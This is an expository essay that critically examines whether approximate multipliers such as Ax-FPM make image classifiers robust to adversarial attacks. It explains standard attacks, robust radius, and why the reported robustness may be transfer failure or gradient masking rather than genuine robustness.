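# Approximate Computing and Adversarial Robustness: Changed Decision Boundaries, Hidden Gradients and Genuine Defence

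## Adversarial attacks, approximate hardware and what robustness means

Approximate computing deliberately lets hardware or software give slightly wrong results to save energy, chip area or time. It suits neural networks because they perform a vast number of multiplications and usually reach the same answer when some of the products are slightly off. Neural networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them. *Defensive Approximation* (Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues, 2020) connected the two subjects by proposing to use the errors of approximate hardware as a defence against adversarial examples.

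They trained an image classifier in the ordinary way, kept every weight, and replaced the multiplication circuit (in simulation) with a simpler one that gets many products wrong. They then used eight standard attacks to create adversarial examples against the original network and tested them on the altered one. On handwritten digits, all of these examples fooled the original network, but only 1% to 28%, depending on the attack, fooled the altered one. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell only from 97.93% to 97.67%. An attacker with full access to the altered network could still fool it, but had to change the image more. *Defending with Errors* (2022) extended the work to a larger network, VGG-11, and *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (2024) tested other multiplier designs.

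A network seems harder to fool when the same weights run on less exact hardware, even without retraining. The network may be more robust, or the usual attacks may be failing to find adversarial examples that still exist, about as close to the original images as before.

Past evaluations give good reason to take that possibility seriously. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its guide to attacks on machine learning that researchers have a history of testing defences against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks then break them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences from a single conference appeared strong because attacks could not use their gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one in part.

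### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Take a classifier f that labels an input x correctly as y. An adversarial example is a second input x′ = x + δ such that

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

Here δ is the change, or perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly makes the norm and the budget part of the definition, because calling a network "robust" means little without specifying both.

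Two norms come up throughout this literature. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. They can rank the same two changes in opposite order. A digit from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in L∞ but 2.8 in L2, while turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in both. L∞ and L2 results for the same network therefore measure robustness to different kinds of change, and neither norm matches human perception very well.

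*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses just a weighted sum to explain why such small changes matter. If the n weights in the sum have an average magnitude of m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average magnitude of 0.05 and a shift of 0.1, the sum rises by about 3.9. This effect grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ size of the change stays at 0.1. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

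Researchers usually summarise a network's resistance as its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. This figure depends heavily on the attack used.

### How the attacks work

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, applies the weighted-sum argument to a whole network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, the penalty the network incurs for a wrong answer, with respect to the input. For each pixel, the sign of the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction, once:

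x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

It is crude and fast. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST it drove the error rate of a simple one-layer classifier to 99.9%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one. After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the new point and, if the image exceeds the budget, replaces it with the nearest allowed image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around an image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The networks they tested had gradients that were a decent guide to the loss, so the evidence doesn't automatically extend to hardware where gradients may be a poor guide.

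FGSM and PGD work within a fixed perturbation budget, so their results are reported as success rates. Two other attacks are measured by distance, because they look for the smallest change that works. *DeepFool* (2015) treats the network as linear near the current image. A linear classifier's decision boundary, where the label changes from one class to another, is made of flat pieces, so the shortest step to the nearest piece is easy to calculate. The attacker takes that step, builds a new linear approximation at the point reached, and repeats until the network's label changes.

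The other is the attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It minimises a sum of two terms,

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ),

where g is positive until the network gives the wrong label the attacker wants, and zero from then on. The constant c sets how much the attacker cares about fooling the network compared with keeping the change small. Too small a value and the attack fails; too large and it produces needlessly big changes. Carlini and Wagner search for a good value by bisection, and in their comparison of design choices they ran 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 values of c. This makes the attack slow, but it tends to find closer adversarial examples than the older methods did.

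All four attacks need a gradient, whereas decision-based attacks use only the labels the network returns. In the Boundary Attack, the attacker starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and walks at random along the decision boundary towards the original image, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. HopSkipJump works similarly but uses a batch of queries to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and so needs fewer queries overall. Score-based attacks, which estimate a gradient from the network's output scores, fall between the two groups.

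### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network, its weights and its defence. If the device uses an approximate multiplier, the attacker must also know that multiplier or be able to run it. An attacker who has every weight but runs the network on a normal computer is attacking a version with exact multiplication, not the one in the device.

An attacker without that knowledge can still try a transfer attack, which uses adversarial examples built on one network against another. This often works, and one common explanation, reported by NIST, is that different networks learn overlapping decision boundaries. In what Guesmi and colleagues call a transferability attack, the attacker builds the examples on the exact network (the trained weights with correct multiplication) and tries them on the approximate network (the same weights with an approximate multiplier).

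The substitute-model setting gives the attacker even less access: no weights, only the ability to send inputs to the device and read the labels it returns. The attacker trains a copy of the model on those labels, attacks the copy as a white box, and transfers the resulting adversarial examples to the device. Guesmi and colleagues call this their black-box attack.

The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump can query an approximate network directly, but in *Defensive Approximation* they ran on the exact network or on a substitute, and the approximate network received only the finished images. The low success rates for these two attacks therefore measure transfer. They are no evidence of how often a decision-based attack would succeed if it queried the approximate network itself.

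### Approximate computing and why networks tolerate it

A modern image classifier can require tens of billions of multiply-and-add operations, and chips built for the purpose contain thousands of circuits dedicated to them. *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues, 2022) surveys ways to reduce the size and power use of those circuits. The multiplier is the usual target because it is larger and uses more power than the adder. The savings are limited because memory takes between 30% and 80% of a system's energy, by the survey's figures, but *MAx-DNN* (Leon, Makris and colleagues, 2025) reports energy gains of up to 54% for at most a 4% loss of accuracy.

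An approximate multiplier is a simplified multiplication circuit that gets some products wrong. Its designers can choose which inputs cause errors. For example, the design in *Low Power Approximate Multiplier Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) has a building block that gives a wrong result for only one combination of input bits, which should occur in about one in 256 cases.

Networks can tolerate these errors for two reasons. The label depends only on which class has the highest final score, so an error that leaves the same class on top doesn't change the label. Each unit also adds up many products, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but errors that lean one way accumulate. *Approximate Multiplier Induced Error Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes tests with artificial errors in three sizes of ResNet, a common family of image classifiers. As the errors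 grew, the share of images whose true label was among the network's five best guesses fell from the high 80s to below 10%. Consistent bias was the main cause, and the deepest network failed earliest. Armeniakos and colleagues likewise mention a very deep ResNet that lost considerable accuracy for an energy saving of just 10%. A small digit classifier that works well with an inaccurate multiplier is therefore weak evidence that large networks will too.

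Approximate multipliers are one form of inexact hardware, and other forms produce different kinds of error. Reduced precision stores numbers with fewer bits. Quantisation converts weights, and often intermediate values, to small integers, typically of 8 bits. The bfloat16 format keeps the range of an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number but cuts its fraction from 23 bits to 7. In both cases the multiplier works correctly, but its inputs have lost some detail. Analogue computation represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages and currents, so its errors come from electrical noise and small differences between components. Those errors can change from run to run and from chip to chip, whereas an approximate multiplier of the kind Guesmi and colleagues built makes the same error whenever it multiplies the same two numbers.

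### One set of weights, two functions

Because the errors repeat, the approximate network computes a definite function, but it is different from the one the exact network computes. The function a network computes depends on its arithmetic as well as its weights.

Even on ordinary computers, a network's behaviour can depend on the arithmetic used to run it. In standard single-precision arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, while in double precision it comes out as 1, and reordering a sum can have a similar effect. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use such differences to build networks that behave well in one computing environment and badly in another with the same weights. They argue that a proof about the ideal network need not hold for the network running on a device, and that a search for adversarial examples tests the device only if it uses the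 device's own arithmetic.

Their networks were malicious by design, and rounding rarely matters so much in practice. But an approximate multiplier introduces far larger errors than rounding does, throughout the network and on every input. The exact and approximate networks may agree on nearly all ordinary test images and still place their decision boundaries differently, so an adversarial example that fools one may not fool the other.

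### The robust radius

Underneath all these attack results lies a quantity that doesn't mention attacks. The robust radius of a network at an input x is the size of the smallest change that alters its label:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes this geometrically, for the L2 norm, as the distance from x to the decision boundary. This distance depends only on the function, the input and the norm, not on how clever the attacker is.

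Researchers usually cannot compute r(x) exactly, but they can bound it. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) notes that finding the exact value is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of unit. This means that no known method scales to large networks in the worst case. A certificate is a proof that no change smaller than some size alters the label, which gives a lower bound on r(x). *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists several ways to obtain one, including networks designed to limit how fast their scores can change, and random smoothing of the classifier, which gives a guarantee with high probability.

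An attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the label. If an attacker finds a change of size 3 that alters it, the smallest such change is of size 3 or less. It may be smaller because the problem is non-convex, so the search can stop at a poor local optimum. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) notes that most practical attacks cannot guarantee to reach the minimum. Even adding random noise until the label flips gives a valid upper bound, though usually a very loose one.

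Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepFool needs a change of size 1.2 on the exact network and 3.0 on the approximate one. These results show only that the exact network's radius is at most 1.2 and the approximate network's is at most 3.0. The true radii could be 1.0 and 0.9, which would make the approximate network's radius the smaller of the two. We can infer that the approximate network has a larger radius only if we assume that the attack comes about equally close to the minimum on both networks. That assumption is in dispute because the approximate multiplier may have spoiled the gradient DeepFool relies on.

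Success rates have the same defect. When one attack fails on an image, another may still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. On one MNIST classifier trained on adversarial examples, the attack in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) gave an estimate of robust accuracy more than 22 percentage points lower than a version of PGD had. Earlier, defensive distillation, a method of training on softened labels, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's new attacks then succeeded against distilled networks on every image, which showed that the existing attacks had missed adversarial examples.

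### Three claims that the experiments can support

"Approximate hardware makes networks more robust" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

In the strong sense, calling an approximate network more robust means that the function it computes has a larger robust radius than the exact network's for most inputs, in some stated norm. If the radius at an image exceeds the attack budget, no attack within that budget can succeed there, regardless of what the attacker knows or what methods people invent later.

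Robustness can mean that attacks made elsewhere do not transfer. This describes only the particular images an attacker built on the exact network or on a substitute. Low transfer is useful against someone who doesn't know what hardware the device contains, but it is a bad measure of how vulnerable the device is. Results from Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this, though they did not draw this conclusion. They had one network with no defence and another trained to resist FGSM. Adversarial examples built on the defended network fooled the undefended one 40.9% of the time, so by this measure a network with no protection resisted more than half of these attacks. FGSM aimed directly at that kind of undefended network fooled it 89.4% of the time.

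Robustness can also mean that attacks are harder to compute. The adversarial examples still exist, perhaps at the same distance as before, but the usual search misses them or takes much longer to find them. This has some value because attackers have limited time and money. How long the protection lasts depends on how hard it is to improve the search, and the history of defensive distillation suggests it may not last long.

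The transfer and substitute-model results in *Defensive Approximation* are evidence that attacks transfer poorly. In the white-box results, attackers needed larger changes, which could mean that the radius had grown or that the search had become harder. More runs of the same two white-box attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, would not separate these explanations. Certificates could, as could attacks that do not need the gradient, which the hardware may have damaged. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

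## What an approximate multiplier changes inside a network

How approximate hardware changes a network's calculations determines whether it enlarges the robust radius or only hampers attacks. In their first experiments, Guesmi and colleagues used their approximate floating-point multiplier, Ax-FPM, only in the network's convolution layers. These layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and respond strongly wherever the image matches the filter. The additions and the final layers stayed exact.

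### From floating-point numbers to adders

A computer stores a 32-bit floating-point number in three parts: 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Its value is normally

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction.

The last factor, the mantissa, is at least 1 and less than 2. The number 0.375, for example, is 2⁻² × 1.5.

To multiply two such numbers, a circuit works out the sign, adds the exponents, multiplies the mantissas and rounds the result. Ax-FPM approximates only the mantissa multiplication, which uses 81% of the multiplier's power and where errors are limited in size. The product of two mantissas is at least 1 and the circuit cannot output 4 or more, so the result can never be more than four times the correct value, whereas a single wrong bit at the top of the exponent could change it by a factor of 2¹²⁸.

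The mantissa has 24 bits, counting the leading 1 that the format leaves out. The circuit, called an array multiplier, multiplies two mantissas by long multiplication. It multiplies the first by each bit of the second, which gives 24 rows, each either a copy of the first mantissa or all zeros. It then shifts each row one place further left than the row before and adds them all up. Simple logic gates produce the rows, and a grid of small circuits called full adders sums them. *Comparative Study of Approximate Multipliers* (Masadeh, Hasan and Tahar, 2018) gives a formula for arrays of any size, by which a 24-bit array needs 576 gates and 552 full adders. Guesmi and colleagues built their array multiplier from a much cruder adder.

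### The AMA5 adder

A full adder adds three bits, A, B and C, where C is normally the carry from a neighbouring adder. It outputs a two-bit number, with the left bit called Carry and the right bit called Sum. The value of this number is 2 × Carry + Sum, which in an exact adder always equals A + B + C.

AMA5, the fifth in a family of "approximate mirror adders", does no adding at all. It copies one input to each output and ignores the third:

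Sum = B, Carry = A.

The table below compares the two adders on all eight possible inputs. Each output lists Carry first and Sum second, so 10 means two and 11 means three.

| Inputs ABC | Exact output | AMA5 output | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 00 | 0 |
| 001 | 01 | 00 | −1 |
| 010 | 01 | 01 | 0 |
| 011 | 10 | 01 | −1 |
| 100 | 01 | 10 | +1 |
| 101 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 110 | 10 | 11 | +1 |
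| 111 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The pattern follows from a line of algebra. AMA5 outputs 2A + B where the right answer is A + B + C, so its error is

(2A + B) − (A + B + C) = A − C.

The adder's error does not depend on B. The adder is correct in the four rows where A equals C, one too high in the two rows where A is 1 and C is 0, and one too low in the two rows where A is 0 and C is 1. If all eight rows occurred equally often, the errors would average zero.

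These errors need not average zero in a multiplier, though. An error of 1 in column k (counting from zero on the right) changes the product by 2ᵏ, so the total error is the sum of 2ᵏ(A − C) over all the adders, where A and C are the bits that actually arrive at each one. The product is therefore too large when more ones reach the A inputs than the C inputs, especially in the high columns. An adder whose C input is fixed at 0, as can happen at the edges of an array, can only err upwards. Reordering the three inputs doesn't change an exact adder's result, but it can change AMA5's, so two multipliers built from the same AMA5 adders could have different errors.

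Masadeh, Hasan and Tahar (2019), in *Error Analysis of Approximate Array Multipliers*, tested an 8-bit multiplier made entirely of these adders on every possible pair of inputs. It got 98% of the products wrong, by an average of 66% of the correct value. When they used AMA5 only for the lowest 7 of the 16 output bits, the average error fell to 1.5%, although 87% of the products were still wrong. A designer who only wanted to save energy would normally choose something like the second version. According to *Defending with Errors*, the extreme design was deliberate, because the errors had to be large enough to influence the network's behaviour.

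AMA5 needs 8 transistors, while an exact adder needs 28. The complete Ax-FPM uses 49% of the energy of an exact 32-bit multiplier and takes 29% of the time. But an exact multiplier for the shorter bfloat16 format uses only 40% of the energy, so the reason to choose Ax-FPM over shorter numbers must be its speed or its supposed effect on robustness.

### Errors over 100 million products

Guesmi and colleagues ran Ax-FPM on 100 million random pairs of numbers between −1 and 1, the range in which most of a network's internal calculations fall. The mean relative error was 0.33, and in 96% of cases the result was larger in magnitude than the exact product. The average error is half what Masadeh and colleagues found for their 8-bit array, probably in part because they included very small whole numbers, whereas a mantissa always begins with a 1. The wiring may also differ.

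The error can also jump when the inputs change only slightly. Numbers close in value can have quite different bits, as 7 (0111) and 8 (1000) do. In an exact multiplier, the carries ensure that nearly equal inputs give nearly equal products. AMA5 ignores its C input, so it lacks this guarantee, and a tiny change to one pixel can make a product jump. These jumps are a problem for any attack that relies on gradients.

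Finally, larger inputs tend to produce larger errors. Guesmi and colleagues base much of their explanation on this pattern, but some of it comes from the number format alone. Ax-FPM handles exponents exactly, so its relative error depends only on the two mantissas. For example, 0.75 × 0.75 and 0.375 × 0.375 have the same relative error because all four numbers have a mantissa of 1.5. The first product is four times as large, so its absolute error is too. An error that grows in proportion to the product increases large and small products by the same factor, so it doesn't make the large ones stand out more.

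### Stronger features and higher confidence

The explanation that Guesmi and colleagues offer for their network's robustness comes down to three premises:

1. Ax-FPM adds its largest errors to the largest products, so a filter responds even more strongly where the image matches it.
2. These stronger responses carry through the later layers and raise the network's confidence in the correct class.
3. A more confident network needs a larger change to its input before its label changes.

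For the first premise, they compared one filter with six images that ranged from very unlike it to very like it. Ax-FPM gave higher results than exact multiplication for the similar images and lower results for the dissimilar ones, and the gap widened as the similarity rose. This is weak evidence, partly because they tested only one filter. Also, if Ax-FPM just enlarged every product by a third, the gap would still widen with the size of the response, and negative results would still become lower.

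There is a good theoretical reason to take plain enlargement seriously. Kim, Del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Approximate Multiplication on Convolutional Neural Networks*, consider a multiplier whose average relative error is e. Over a filter's many products the individual errors tend to average out, so an exact response s becomes approximately

s′ = (1 + e) · s.

Every response grows or shrinks by the same factor, which hardly affects the ranking of the classes. Kim and colleagues use this to explain why approximate multipliers reduce accuracy so little. The main multiplier they tested made products 5.9% too small on average, but five large networks using it stayed within about half a percentage point of their usual top-five error once the researchers had corrected some stored constants for the change of scale.

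The result depends on two conditions. The multiplier must treat positive and negative products alike, and its errors must be spread evenly over the range of inputs. Ax-FPM seems to meet the first, since it handles the sign separately. The condition explains an apparent conflict with *Approximate Multiplier Induced Error Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, which identifies average error as the main danger. When each entry of a layer's output is a sum of m products, and each product has an error with mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared distortion of one entry is

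mσ² + m²μ².

The second term grows with the square of m, so in a large layer even a small average error soon dominates. But in that paper's main experiments, the injected error had the same average for positive and negative products, which shifts every sum in one direction. Ax-FPM pushes positive products up and negative ones down, which is closer to stretching the sums than shifting them.

Ax-FPM probably fails the second condition, because its errors depend heavily on the bits it receives. A trained filter's weights are fixed, so each weight always supplies the same bits to the multiplier and may have its own typical error. Averaged over many images, one weight might behave as if it were 20% larger and its neighbour as if it were 45% larger (the figures are invented). This would change the filter slightly as well as strengthen its response. Averaging across products is also weak in small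 layers. A filter in the first layer of a standard LeNet-5, the digit classifier in these experiments, adds up only 25 products. Kim and colleagues found that the uneven part of the error was 4% to 6% of the outputs' own variance in ordinary networks, but 15% to 20% in networks with layers that add up few products.

Larger networks give direct evidence that Ax-FPM does more than rescale. In *Defending with Errors*, Guesmi and colleagues used approximate multiplication in every layer of AlexNet and VGG-11, and tested each network on images that its exact version had classified correctly. AlexNet kept the right label on 85.7% of its images and VGG-11 on 73.2%. Scaling alone could change a few labels, because each layer also adds constants that would not grow in proportion. But making just the first layer exact raised the figures to 98.3% and 97.2%, although the remaining layers still enlarged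 their products. The damage therefore came mostly from what Ax-FPM did to the first layer's responses. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that the errors bring out useful features, at least in these networks. It is also the opposite of what one would expect from Kim and colleagues' argument that early layers can tolerate more error.

The second premise has better support. A network's last layer produces one score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

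pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

Guesmi and colleagues define confidence as the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes. They measured it on 1,000 MNIST digits, 100 from each class. Fewer than 20% of the images had a confidence above 0.8 on the exact network, compared with 74.5% on the approximate one, and confidence rose for 97.6% of the images. *Defending with Errors* also compares the scores before softmax, averaged over five images of the same class. The approximate network again gave the correct class a higher score than the exact network did.

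Confidence did rise on this network, but larger responses alone could explain much of the rise. Suppose each of LeNet-5's two convolution layers makes its responses about 1.33 times as large. Ignoring the bias terms, the final scores would be about 1.8 times as large. If only the top two classes matter, every image with a confidence above roughly 0.69 on the exact network would rise above 0.8, even if the filters were no better at telling the digits apart.

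### Multiplying every score by ten

The third premise connects confidence to robustness, but multiplying all of a trained network's final scores by 10 raises its confidence without changing which class it predicts. If the correct class for some image has a score of 2, one other class has 1 and the remaining eight have 0, softmax gives the correct class 0.41 and the runner-up 0.15. The confidence is the difference between them, 0.26. After the multiplication, the scores are 20, 10 and 0, and the confidence is 0.9999.

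The network's confidence is now close to 100%, but its decisions haven't changed. The class that had the highest score still has it for every possible input, including every adversarial example. The decision boundary is where it was, so the robust radius is the same for every image and in every norm. Higher confidence alone doesn't mean that an attacker needs a larger perturbation.

*Defending with Errors* argues that an attacker facing higher confidence needs more noise to bring the true class down and another class up. This sounds reasonable, and it would be right if the same noise had the same effect on both networks. In the thought experiment it has ten times the effect. Let m(x) be the margin, the true class's score before softmax minus the highest other score, and let D(x, ε) be the most that any change of size ε or less can reduce it. Leaving ties aside, the label survives all such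 changes exactly when

D(x, ε) < m(x).

Multiplying the scores by 10 multiplies both sides by 10. To support the premise, Guesmi and colleagues would have to show that Ax-FPM raised the margin by a larger factor than it raised D. If the margin doubled and D grew by 50%, for example, the approximate network would tolerate larger changes.

Measuring D is hard because it requires finding the most damaging change within the budget, which is what an attacker tries to do. For many ordinary networks, a certificate avoids this search by proving a limit on how steeply the scores can change. Ax-FPM makes the scores jump, so the proof would have to cover the jumps as well as the slope. The confidence measurements therefore don't remove the earlier doubt about the white-box attacks.

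*Defending with Errors* reports that, on approximate networks, images with high pre-softmax confidence withstood large perturbations, while those with much lower confidence could eventually be turned into adversarial examples. Such a link is plausible within one network, where all the images share the same scale of scores, but it is little help in comparing networks with different scales. The paper also attributes some of the most resistant cases to a gradient of almost zero, so the attack may simply have stalled on those images.

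The theoretical argument has a similar gap, because it relies on a theorem about a different probability. Guesmi and colleagues support their confidence results with a theorem about random smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and the most common label becomes the output. The theorem guarantees that label within a larger radius when the top class has a higher probability. That probability is the share of noisy copies that receive the label, whereas Guesmi and colleagues use the output of softmax. Multiplying the classifier's scores by 10 raises the top class's softmax output but doesn't change its share of the copies, because every copy keeps its label.

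A comparison with ordinary bfloat16 arithmetic doesn't settle the matter either. Guesmi and colleagues found that bfloat16 raised neither confidence nor resistance to transferred attacks, as their explanation would predict. But bfloat16's errors are orders of magnitude smaller than Ax-FPM's, so it would probably have little effect whether or not their explanation is right.

A simple experiment, requiring no attacks, would be to run the same 1,000 digits through both networks, find the single factor that best converts the exact scores into the approximate ones, and measure the remaining difference. If almost none remains, Ax-FPM has only scaled up the scores. If the correct class still has a larger relative lead, the claim about stronger features becomes more interesting, though it would still need a test of D. In the bfloat16 version of the approximate LeNet-5, one image takes 9 seconds with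 parallel processing, so all 1,000 would take about two and a half hours. The multiplier and the approximate layers are publicly available in *Implementation of our proposed defense strategy against adversarial attacks "Defensive Approximation (DA)"*.

Another useful control would be an exact network with its scores multiplied until its confidence matched the approximate network's. This scaling would not change its robust radius, so if an attack did worse against the scaled network, the attack would be at fault. This could well happen, because very large scores can shrink the gradient that some attacks use to almost nothing. One could also test a multiplier that makes products smaller, such as the main one in Kim and colleagues' study. If the confidence explanation is right, such a multiplier should tend to make a network less robust.

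### How unsure the exact network was

The exact network's confidence was much lower than its accuracy warranted. It classifies about 98% of test digits correctly, but more than 80% of the sampled images had a confidence of 0.8 or less. Since the softmax outputs add up to 1, the output for the true class of such an image can be at most 0.9.

This is probably not typical of a well-trained digit classifier. The usual training loss for one image is −ln p, where p is the softmax output for the true class, so the loss is 0.105 at p = 0.9 and 0.010 at p = 0.99. Once a network gets nearly all its training images right, it can reduce its loss further just by making its scores larger, so training usually pushes p close to 1 on a task as easy as MNIST. Stopping training early could keep the scores low, as could strong regularisation, which discourages large weights. Dropout, which randomly disables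 units and is meant only for training, could also keep them low if it were left on during testing.

The exact network's low baseline confidence left Ax-FPM a lot of room to raise it. If the exact network had already given most digits a confidence of 0.99, enlarging its scores in the same way would have made hardly any visible difference. Repeating the attacks on such a baseline would help test whether the rise in softmax confidence explains the approximate network's resistance. If that network still resisted the attacks just as well, the rise could hardly be the reason.

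## A decision boundary that has moved and one that is farther away

The most striking results for Ax-FPM come from transfer tests. Guesmi and colleagues ran their eight attacks with LeNet-5 on MNIST and with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using Ax-FPM only in the convolution layers. They also tried the substitute-model attack on LeNet-5.

The table lists the share of images that fooled the approximate network. The JSMA attack changes a small number of influential pixels, and local search is a score-based attack.

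| Attack | LeNet-5, built on exact network | LeNet-5, built on substitute | AlexNet, built on exact network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 22% | 38% |
| PGD | 28% | 0% | 31% |
| JSMA | 9% | 13% | 32% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1% | 0% | 17% |
| DeepFool | 17% | 25% | 35% |
| Local search | 18% | 26% | 36% |
| Boundary Attack | 17% | 27% | 37% |
| HopSkipJump | 2% | 0% | 12% |

Against the exact networks, every one of these attacks had a success rate of 100%, even when the attacker worked from a substitute.

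*Defending with Errors* compares Ax-FPM with two other kinds of reduced precision, using AlexNet and three of the attacks. The percentages again show how often an image built on the exact network fooled the other one.

| Attack | bfloat16 | 4-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights only | Ax-FPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 60% | 61% | 38% |
| PGD | 100% | 74% | 73% | 31% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 68% | 68% | 17% |

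The 4-bit networks were trained separately because reducing an already trained network to 4 bits loses too much accuracy. Although the Ax-FPM network kept the exact network's weights, it shared fewer adversarial examples with that network than the 4-bit networks did.

Guesmi and colleagues give two different explanations for these results. In *Defending with Errors* they suggest that quantisation tends to smooth the decision boundary, while Ax-FPM makes it "randomly different from the initial model". Elsewhere they suggest that the approximation pushes the boundary farther from the image. Moving the boundary at random will block many adversarial images built for the original network, but it makes attacking the approximate network directly harder only if the boundary ends up farther from the image.

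### A boundary that shifts by 0.05

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the difference between these claims. Suppose inputs lie on a line and every test point is exactly 1.00 from the exact network's boundary. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change moves each point by 1.01, just far enough to cross. Suppose also that the approximate network's boundary is 0.05 farther away for half the points and 0.05 nearer for the other half.

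The points with a boundary at 0.95 still change label. The points with a boundary at 1.05 don't, because the attacker stopped at 1.01. Transfer has dropped from 100% to 50%, but the average distance to the boundary is still 1.00. An attacker with access to the approximate network would move half the points by 0.96 and the rest by 1.06, which averages 1.01, the same as before.

The attacker doesn't need that access. Moving every point by 1.20 always crosses both boundaries, though the change is about a fifth larger. A transfer test therefore compares how far the boundary moved with how far the attack overshot it, and a low result can come from a small overshoot as easily as from a large movement.

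The bfloat16 result is consistent with this. If all the images still worked, the attacks must have pushed them past the exact boundary by more than bfloat16 moved it. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) studied even smaller movements in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*. They ran the same network with different software libraries for matrix multiplication, which add up the same numbers in different orders and so round them differently. For a CIFAR-10 network, two libraries running on ordinary processors never gave a Carlini–Wagner image conflicting labels, but 1.76% of the images received conflicting labels when one of the two libraries ran on a graphics processor.

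But the example alone can't explain Ax-FPM's transfer rates. If outward and inward shifts are equally common, at least half of the attacks should transfer, however small the overshoot, because a point that has already crossed the boundary stays across it when the boundary moves inward. Every transfer rate for Ax-FPM is below one half, and the rate for Carlini–Wagner on MNIST is 1%.

### Why fewer than half of the attacks transfer

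The boundary may really have moved outwards for most images. This would be expected if Ax-FPM strengthens useful features, although simply enlarging all the scores would leave the boundary where it was. Guesmi and colleagues also tested the two networks on MNIST digits with added Gaussian noise. Both networks scored 96% with weak noise (a standard deviation of 0.01) and 95.5% with moderate noise (0.05). With strong noise (0.1), the approximate network scored 94% and the exact one 93%. The researchers take this as a sign that the boundary is now farther away.

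A difference of one percentage point in one of three comparisons is weak evidence. All the figures are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be if the test used 200 images, and in that case the difference is two images. Random noise is also a poor way to measure the distance to the nearest decision boundary.

HEAP, an earlier approximate multiplier from some of the same researchers, provides a better test of whether amplification stops attacks from transferring. Ax-FPM nearly always gives a larger result than the exact product, but HEAP does so in only 34% of cases. If amplification were the cause, HEAP should stop far fewer attacks. In the tests by Guesmi and colleagues, it stopped about as many, and only 6% of Carlini–Wagner images and 30% of PGD images fooled the network that used it. The 34% is a frequency, so a few large upward errors could still outweigh many small downward ones, but the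 result counts against amplification as the main reason for poor transfer. It suggests that errors in either direction can stop attacks from transferring, provided they are large and depend on the input.

Another explanation is that the boundary has moved without becoming farther away. An image has hundreds of pixels, so an attacker can change it in a great many directions, and a good attack picks the one in which the exact network's boundary is unusually near. The approximate network's boundary may be just as near, but in a slightly different direction.

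The geometry is simple if both boundaries are flat. Suppose both lie at the same distance r from an image, with an angle θ between the directions in which they are nearest. The smallest change that reaches the exact boundary has length r. Measured towards the approximate boundary, this change covers only r cos θ, which is less than r, so it falls short. To reach the approximate boundary while still moving in the same direction, the attacker needs a change of length

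r / cos θ.

At an angle of 10°, the change must be 1.5% longer to transfer. At 30° it must be 15% longer, and at 60° twice as long. At 90° no length is enough. If the attack barely overshoots, even a small angle stops every example from transferring, although the two networks are equally easy to fool.

The main point also holds for curved boundaries. If both networks have a robust radius of r at some image, no change shorter than r fools either of them. The exact network's smallest adversarial example can then fool the approximate network only if that network's boundary is also nearest in the same direction. The one-dimensional example gave a floor of one half because there was no choice of direction on a line.

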